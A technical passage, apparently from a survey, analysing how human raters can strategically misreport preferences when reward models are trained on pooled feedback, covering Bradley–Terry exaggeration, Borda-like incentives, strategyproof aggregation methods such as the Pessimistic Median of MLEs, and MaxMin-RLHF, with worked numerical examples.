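Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, ran a field experiment close to this design. They compared a mean and a median rule for dividing a fixed sum of money between two public projects, so the group set a single number. But they studied how the rule affected participation, not whether people overstated.

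In their laboratory experiment, different people used the mean and the median, so it couldn't separate a person's habits from their response to the rule. Participants also always played first without information about the others' ideals, and then with it. They were honest less often under the mean once they had that information, but by then they had also had more practice. A new experiment should have each person use both rules, in random order, and give everyone several rounds to learn.

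Harmless lies under the median are a harder problem. A rater who knows that his ideal is well above the median can answer 10 for fun without changing the result, and subtracting that answer from his answer under the mean would hide real exaggeration. Keeping the others' positions secret didn't help in the laboratory, though it ought to have, since a lie might then hurt the rater. Without the information, 16% of proposals under the median were honest, compared with 24% with it, although the order of the rounds may have played a part here too. It would help to have participants practise against known reports first, so that they can see when an overstatement moves the median in a direction they don't want.

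For chatbot feedback, the experimenter should also explain the formula that turns ratings into rewards to only a random half of the participants. Ordinary users rarely know the formula, and they may exaggerate only after somebody explains it to them. If so, plain ratings could work well for years and then fail on whichever subject first attracts an organized campaign.

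## Strategic feedback when a reward model serves people who disagree

The classic argument against stated intensities assumes that people report numbers and a rule adds them up. Reward training usually works differently. Raters often say only which reply is better, a formula turns their choices into rewards, and developers tune a policy on those rewards. A developer who fears an organized campaign might therefore hope to stop exaggeration by removing the slider for rating intensity and asking only for a choice.

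### Binary answers also express strength

Removing the slider doesn't prevent exaggeration, because the Bradley–Terry formula estimates the strength of a preference from its consistency, and raters can choose how consistent to be. Suppose a rater's true difference between two kinds of reply, A and B, is 1. Under the formula, he picks A in about 73 of 100 comparisons, and a reward model fitted to his answers alone recovers a difference of about 1. If he picks A 99 times instead, the fitted difference is ln 99, or about 4.6. If he picks A every time, no finite difference fits best, and the fitted difference keeps growing until a penalty or the end of training stops it.

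The effect is smaller when developers pool his answers with other people's. Suppose the four painkiller raters each answer the same number of comparisons. The three who prefer A each have a true difference of 1, and the fourth has a true difference of 3 in favour of B.

| Who always picks his favourite | Share of answers for A | Fitted lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56% | 0.24 |
| One of A's supporters | 63% | 0.52 |
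| All three of A's supporters | 76% | 1.16 |
| Only the fourth rater | 55% | 0.19 |
| All four | 75% | 1.10 |

Summing utilities gives a tie, but A leads even when everyone is honest. Tripling the strength of a preference only raises how often a rater chooses the preferred option from 73% to 95%, so the formula understates the fourth rater's view. At 95%, he also has almost no room to exaggerate, while his opponents have plenty. With binary answers, exaggeration mainly helps people whose preferences are mild. Once everyone exaggerates, the reward model reflects the three-to-one majority but not the strength of anyone's preference.

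Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater in their model always gains by answering as if all his preferences were stronger than they are, and gains more the more he exaggerates. They assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the training queries resemble those the system will face, and that each rater supplies the same share of the labels on every query. No report is the best one, just as on a scale without limits. The damage is limited, though, because a rater can pick his favourite at most 100% of the time.

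### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

Raters can also gain by choosing the response they like less. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what a single reward model learns from people who want different things. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who gave it. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, the reward model ranks responses by their average chance of beating another response, which is the Borda count expressed as a share of wins. Regression on honest ratings would instead recover each response's average utility.

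Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. If 80% of users lose 1 point by reading about it and 20% gain 10, users gain 1.2 points on average, but the reward model still gives the information a lower score.

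A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the earlier Borda example, the third rater made B win by moving A from second place to last. He can do the same in a queue of comparisons by choosing C and D over A whenever those pairs come up. A's share of wins falls from 8 in 9 to 6 in 9, and B leads with 7 in 9. Every answer is binary, but some of his now misstate which option he prefers.

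Real training data fit the theorem's assumptions only loosely. The pairs come from the current model's replies, so common kinds of reply count for more in the average than rare ones. A rater who wants a reply to rank low has to guess which others it will be compared with.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting rules, suggests switching to rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging. One such rule picks any response that beats every other head to head. Gibbard's theorem applies to these rules too, so they can make lying harder or rarer but can't rule it out.

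Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response, which shows where raters disagree. In a test on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without being given any information about it. When they penalized responses with widely spread scores, the reward model preferred far fewer jailbroken replies, meaning replies to prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

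Penalizing disagreement helps against jailbreaks, but it could also give more power to a strategic rater who wants to block a response. Suppose the developer scores each response by its mean rating minus the standard deviation. If ten raters all rate a response 1, it scores 1. If one of them switches to 0, the mean falls by only 0.1, but the score falls by 0.4, to 0.6.

### What a rater gains by moving a reward

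A rater cares about rewards only because they change what the chatbot does. Most papers write β for the strength of the penalty on straying from the original model, where the formula given earlier used it for the weakness. With their convention, the tuned policy is

π(a) proportional to π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β),

where π_ref(a) is the original probability of response a. Let u(a) be the rater's true utility for a, and let ū be the average utility that the current policy gives him. If r(a) rises by a small amount ε, the probability of a rises by π(a)(1 − π(a))ε/β, and the probability of every other response b falls by π(a)π(b)ε/β. Adding up the effects on his utility gives a gain, per unit of reward, of

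π(a) × (u(a) − ū) / β.

So he wants a higher reward for every response that is better than what he gets now, and a lower one for every response that is worse. Suppose the policy gives three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and he values them at 1, 0.6 and 0. Then ū is 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68. With β = 1, his gains from raising the three rewards are 0.16, −0.024 and −0.136. He therefore does best by giving the second response the lowest possible rating, even though he values it at 0.6.

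He also has no reason to stop partway. Raising r(a) moves ū towards u(a) but never past it, so the gain never changes sign. If he can move each reward only within fixed limits, his best report is an extreme ballot, as under range normalization. The table shows his average utility when he can raise or lower each reward by up to 0.5. An honest report changes the three rewards by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.5, matching the spacing of his utilities.

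| Current probabilities | Current ū | Honest report | Middling response at the bottom | Middling response at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the chatbot serves him badly, so he gives the middling response the top rating because it would be an improvement. As the chatbot gets better for him, the same response no longer meets his standard. A developer who compared his ratings over the months might conclude that his tastes had changed.

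Binary comparisons don't remove this incentive. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, so the chatbot hardly ever gives the response he likes least. His average utility ū is now 0.77. A comparison between his second and third choices raises the reward of the one he picks and lowers the reward of the other. If each moves by 0.1, honestly picking the second lowers ū from 0.770 to 0.766, while picking the third raises it to 0.773. Lying helps him because it lowers the reward of a common, middling response, and the response it promotes is too rare to matter much.

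Elections offer less scope for this, because a vote can change the outcome only when two options are nearly tied. A policy that samples its responses shifts a little with every change in reward, so a strategic rater always has some influence, though it may be tiny if thousands of others are rating too. The rater does need to know roughly how often the chatbot gives each kind of response, which a regular user can learn by using it.

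### How one rater can steer a shared policy

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such incentives when raters give only binary comparisons. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, using that rater's own private weights. A strategic rater picks false weights and answers every comparison as someone with those weights would. The definition excludes raters who flip individual answers, because they might only be correcting their own mistakes.

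Their simplest example has two raters and two responses that differ on two features, which we can call brevity and warnings. The balanced response scores 0.5 on both, and the short one scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warnings. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warnings, each with a weight of 1.

| | First rater's value, honest | First rater's value, as he reports it | Second rater's value |
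|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Short response | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

If both raters are honest, a method that maximizes the sum picks the balanced response, 1 to 0.75. But the first rater can claim that he gives warnings a weight of −1, though he doesn't mind them at all, and the short response then wins 0.75 to 0.5. His true preference for the short response is only 0.25, too weak to outweigh the second rater's 0.5 for the balanced one, so he triples it. The exaggeration is hard to see because his answers look like those of someone who hates warnings.

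Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example against a method that Huiying Zhong and colleagues published in 2024, which adds up the raters' fitted rewards while allowing for uncertainty. They then show that a single strategic rater can make the method's result almost worthless. In a version with 101 raters, 100 of them value response A at almost exactly 1 and B at 0. The last rater values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B also makes heavy use of a feature nobody cares about, such as semicolons. If the method accepts weights of up to 100, the last rater can falsely report a weight of 100 on semicolons. B then scores 99.995 against A's 99.990, so the group gets a response worth 0.01 in total instead of 99.99, and the last rater gains 0.01.

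This example depends heavily on the wide limit on weights. The honest raters use 1% of the strength they could claim, while the liar uses all of it. Range normalization would give A 100 points and B 1. The proof is a good reason not to add fitted rewards on their original scales, but it doesn't show that one rater can ruin every sum.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method, in the worst case, gives k raters at most 1/k of the total utility they could have had. With ten raters, that is at most 10%, and collecting more data doesn't raise this limit.

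The proof treats reward training as an election and applies Gibbard's theorem, which implies that a deterministic strategyproof method must either follow one rater or choose from a fixed pair of responses. Suppose it follows the first of k raters, who values his favourite response at 1 and his second choice at nearly 1. All the others value his favourite at nearly 0 and his second choice at 1. The method picks his favourite, which is worth about 1 in total, even though his second choice is worth almost k.

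Random dictatorship, which draws one of k raters at random and uses their favourite response, doesn't avoid the loss. If each rater has a different favourite and all share an almost equally good second choice, any draw gives a total value of about 1 and misses a compromise worth almost k. But if every rater values their favourite at 1 and no response below 0, random dictatorship always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible total, because the drawn rater gets 1 and the total can't exceed k. So under these conditions no strategyproof method has a better guarantee than random dictatorship.

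The theorem covers methods that must work for any preferences over any set of responses. Restricting either can help, and Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the responses.

### A median of separate reward models

Their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, keeps the raters' data apart. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable.) It has four steps:

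1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Around each fitted set, mark out the range of weights that the data can't rule out.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's range and take the median for each feature. Repeat for every possible pick, which gives a range of medians.
4. Judge each policy by the least favourable median in that range, and choose the policy that does best.

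The last step is the pessimistic one, and it keeps the policy from relying on weights that the data barely support.

The method also needs a rectangular set of policies, meaning that the developer can set the average level of each feature anywhere between its limits, whatever the levels of the others. The best policy then turns a feature all the way up if its median weight is positive and all the way down if the median is negative. With unlimited data, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, so a rater who wants more warnings gains nothing by claiming a weight of 10 instead of 1.

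Real features often trade off against each other. For example, a reply with more warnings is usually longer. Without the rectangle, exaggeration can again benefit a rater. Suppose a developer sets brevity and warnings, and the squares of the two settings can sum to at most 1. Two raters have brevity weights of 0 and 5, and both have a warning weight of 2. A third rater's true weights are 2 for brevity and 1 for warnings. If he reports them honestly, both medians are 2, the developer sets both features to 0.71, and the policy is worth 2.12 to him. If he instead reports a brevity weight of 4, the medians are 4 for brevity and 2 for warnings, the settings become 0.89 and 0.45, and the policy is worth 2.24 to him, the most that any policy could give him.

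Even with the rectangle, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer sees a limited number of noisy choices rather than a rater's weights. If a rater mildly wants more warnings, his range of plausible weights may include negative values, and the pessimistic step may then count him as opposed. He can move the whole range above zero by answering more consistently. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. The limit on this gain also depends on how well those comparisons cover every policy the developer might end up with, because other raters' lies could lead to any of them.

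They argue that the remaining exaggeration does no harm and may even help, since it protects the correct sign from estimation errors. However, this is the sign of the individual rater's preference, which can differ from the sign of the group's total utility. If most raters mildly want a feature and a minority strongly objects, exaggeration by the majority protects the choice with the lower total utility.

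The paper also limits how much utility the method loses compared with the best policy. When raters are honest, or lie only in ways that never hurt them, the limit is roughly

c₁ × √(d/k) + c₂ × k × √(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. Here d is the number of features, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The first term is for the difference between a median and a mean, and the second is for estimation error. Because the second term contains k, going from 5 raters to 50 would take 100 times as many comparisons from each rater to keep it the same. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and actual errors may grow more slowly.

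### Does the median approach the mean?

The first term comes from a lemma that the gap between the median and the mean of the raters' weights shrinks as the number of raters grows. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the lemma covers every distribution without heavy tails, including skewed ones. The earlier example of 60 raters at −1 and 40 at +2 refutes it. The mean is +0.2 and the median is −1, and the gap stays at 1.2 with a thousand or a million raters in the same proportions.

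The proof bounds the chance that at least half the raters are a given distance from the mean. It assumes that well under half of the population is that far away. This assumption fails in the example, where 60% of raters are more than 1 below the mean. The step works for symmetric distributions, where the population's median and mean are the same.

The rectangle makes the problem less serious because the method only needs the median and the mean to have the same sign, but in this example their signs differ. If the developer can set the feature anywhere from −1 to +1, the best setting is +1, which gives the average rater 0.2. The median method sets it to −1, which gives the average rater −0.2. This average loss of 0.4 per rater doesn't shrink as the developer recruits more people, so the paper's claim that the method converges to the optimal policy is wrong for skewed preferences.

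No repair to the proof could make the claim true for every distribution. Suppose the 40 supporters hold +0.2 instead of +2. The mean is now −0.52, and rejecting the feature is right. A strategyproof method for a single two-way choice has to ignore preference strength, so it receives the same 60–40 vote in both cases and must give the wrong answer in one of them. Neither the incentive result nor the proof that strategyproof methods can lose (k − 1)/k relies on the lemma. The method is still a reasonable choice where opinions are roughly symmetrical, or where the majority also has more at stake.

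### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz and colleagues leave aside the noise in people's answers and ask which strategyproof ways of combining preferences are possible. They again assume that each person values a reply by a weighted sum of its features. For each query, they subtract the second reply's features from the first's and multiply the difference by how far the model's probability of choosing the first reply exceeds one half. Averaging over all queries gives one number per feature, and they call this list of numbers the model's impact. A person's gain from the model, compared with tossing a coin on every query, is the sum of their weights times the corresponding numbers, so two models with the same impact are equally good for everyone.

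The menu argument from voting carries over to impacts. A procedure is strategyproof exactly when each rater faces a menu of impacts that depends only on other people's reports, and always gets his favourite from it. This condition describes all strategyproof procedures without listing them. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that finding an explicit list is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a few options, and they work out two families instead.

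The first family is the vote on each query mentioned earlier. Simple majority works, as does any other rule where an extra vote for a reply never makes that reply less likely and a reply that gets every vote always wins. The second family, random dictatorship, belongs to the first because it chooses each reply with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Gibbard's stricter result doesn't apply because weighted sums of features allow fewer kinds of preference than he assumed, which leaves room for more strategyproof rules.

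A single model can reproduce the random dictatorship's average effect on everyone, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to store a separate model for each rater and draw one at random each time.

Ordinary training on pooled comparisons produces the same model if every rater always picks his favourite. In the painkiller example, a model that answers at the fitted odds then gives A 75% of the time. Raters who are already fully consistent can't overstate the strength of their preferences, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the procedure is strategyproof. The same training method does reward exaggeration when raters sometimes pick the option they like less. The proof also requires the deployed model to answer at the fitted odds, so it doesn't cover a model tuned so hard that 75% becomes near certainty.

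Both families ignore intensity, and the loss can be large. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the possible gain when a few people feel strongly and most feel weakly the other way. In the 60/40 example, always keeping the disputed feature is worth 0.2 points to the average rater. Random dictatorship keeps it 40% of the time, which is worth 0.08, and majority vote removes it, which is worth 0. Random dictatorship therefore protects a strong minority better than majority vote does, but still poorly.

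They also applied these rules to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, the last from 2,387 annotators. Random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the possible gain in all four cases, and it lost less where majorities were larger. On the chatbot data, however, it left some people worse off than a coin toss would have, as did the utilitarian optimum and ordinary pooled training.

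The low losses are reassuring but need careful interpretation, because the researchers inferred the strength of each person's preferences from the consistency of their choices, which can miss a minority with far more at stake. The losses show that consistent minorities rarely faced wavering majorities in these data, but minorities with more at stake may still have been overruled.

### Raters who want influence

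All these results assume that raters care about what the policy does. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume instead that they want weight in future rounds. In each round, raters state the probability that one reply is better than another, and the system averages their answers by weight. It then observes which reply its customers actually prefer and multiplies each rater's weight by

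1 − α × (average squared error of his answers),

where α sets how fast weights fall. As in their later scheme for drivers, which also covers raters who want payment, overstating a probability costs a rater future influence.

The loss of weight from exaggerating builds up over time. For five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12. A rater who always believes 70% but always reports 100% ends with about a third of the weight he would have kept by being honest. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is optimal and that the system's average error approaches that of the best single rater. A plain average does not approach that error, because it keeps giving inaccurate raters the same weight.

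The median fails in this model, although it is the remedy in many others. If raters want the system to choose their number, they have a reason to guess what the median will be and move their reports towards it. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people usually care about the final policy. For raters who do, the median is attractive and Hao and Duan's rule looks vulnerable, because a rater who wants a particular result could build up weight with honest answers and then exaggerate in the last round, when losing weight no longer matters.

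Disagreement is a bigger difficulty. The proof treats a rater's preference as his belief about what customers will prefer. Suppose three quarters of customers like the short painkiller reply, and a rater thinks the warning is essential. If he reports his own view and gives the short reply a probability of 0, his expected error is 0.75. If he forecasts the customers' preference and reports 0.75, the error falls to 0.19. To keep his influence, he has to report his forecast instead of his own view. The simulations drew both the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random, so they don't test a lasting conflict of this kind. The scheme suits questions with an answer that everyone will eventually accept, such as whether a summary left out the main point.

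### One reward model per group or per user

Many of these conflicts arise because one policy has to serve everyone. A user with his own reward model and policy couldn't gain by overruling anybody, but he could still gain by overstating how much he cares. Suppose the original model gives the three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β, the weight on the penalty for straying from that model, is 1. If his reward model records his true utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, the tuned policy gives him an average utility of 0.80. If he answers as if he cared five times as much, his average utility rises to 0.97, because the larger rewards outweigh the penalty.

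This doesn't harm other users. It may harm him, since the penalty is meant to protect him from errors in his own reward model. A developer could instead let him adjust the penalty's strength directly. He also has a good reason to rank responses in their true order, because ranking a middling response too low only means that he sees it less often himself.

Personal reward models need a lot of data from each person, so a developer may prefer one model per group. Members of a group share a model, so they again have an incentive to exaggerate. A rater who supplies 0.1% of the answers in a pool of 1,000 people supplies 5% in a group of 20. If the developer assigns people to groups by how they answer, a campaigner could also imitate nurses until he is placed in their group, then steer its model.

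Separate reward models don't help much if the developer then trains a single policy on all of them. One approach, MaxMin-RLHF, picks the policy that gives the worst-served group the highest value. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that groups can manipulate this too. In an example with the same balanced and short responses, the first group cares only about brevity, and the second gives brevity and warnings a weight of 0.5 each. If both are honest, the balanced response is worth 0.5 to each group, while the short one is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. The balanced response wins because its minimum value is 0.5, compared with 0.375 for the short one. If the first group claims to hate warnings, the balanced response appears to be worth 0 to it, and the short one wins.

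Under a sum, raters gain by overstating how much they want something, and under this rule they gain by overstating how badly off they would be without it. Raters may have the same incentive under the welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose, which guarantee everyone a minimum, because the method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor and identifies them from their reported preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues present the floors as protection against harm and don't claim that the floors are strategyproof.

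Even when everyone shares a policy, keeping a separate model for each rater lets a developer cap what each rater contributes or take a median across raters, as the pessimistic median does. He can't do either once he has pooled anonymous answers, because he no longer knows which answers came from the same rater. With separate models, he can also use one of the Lipschitz-resilient rules.

A more basic limit of separate policies is that they work only when a reply affects just the person who asked for it. A user who wants no alcohol warnings can have a chatbot without them while his neighbour keeps them. But two people who disagree about who should receive a donated kidney can't each have their own answer, and whichever rule settles the question will give them a reason to consider how strongly to state their views.
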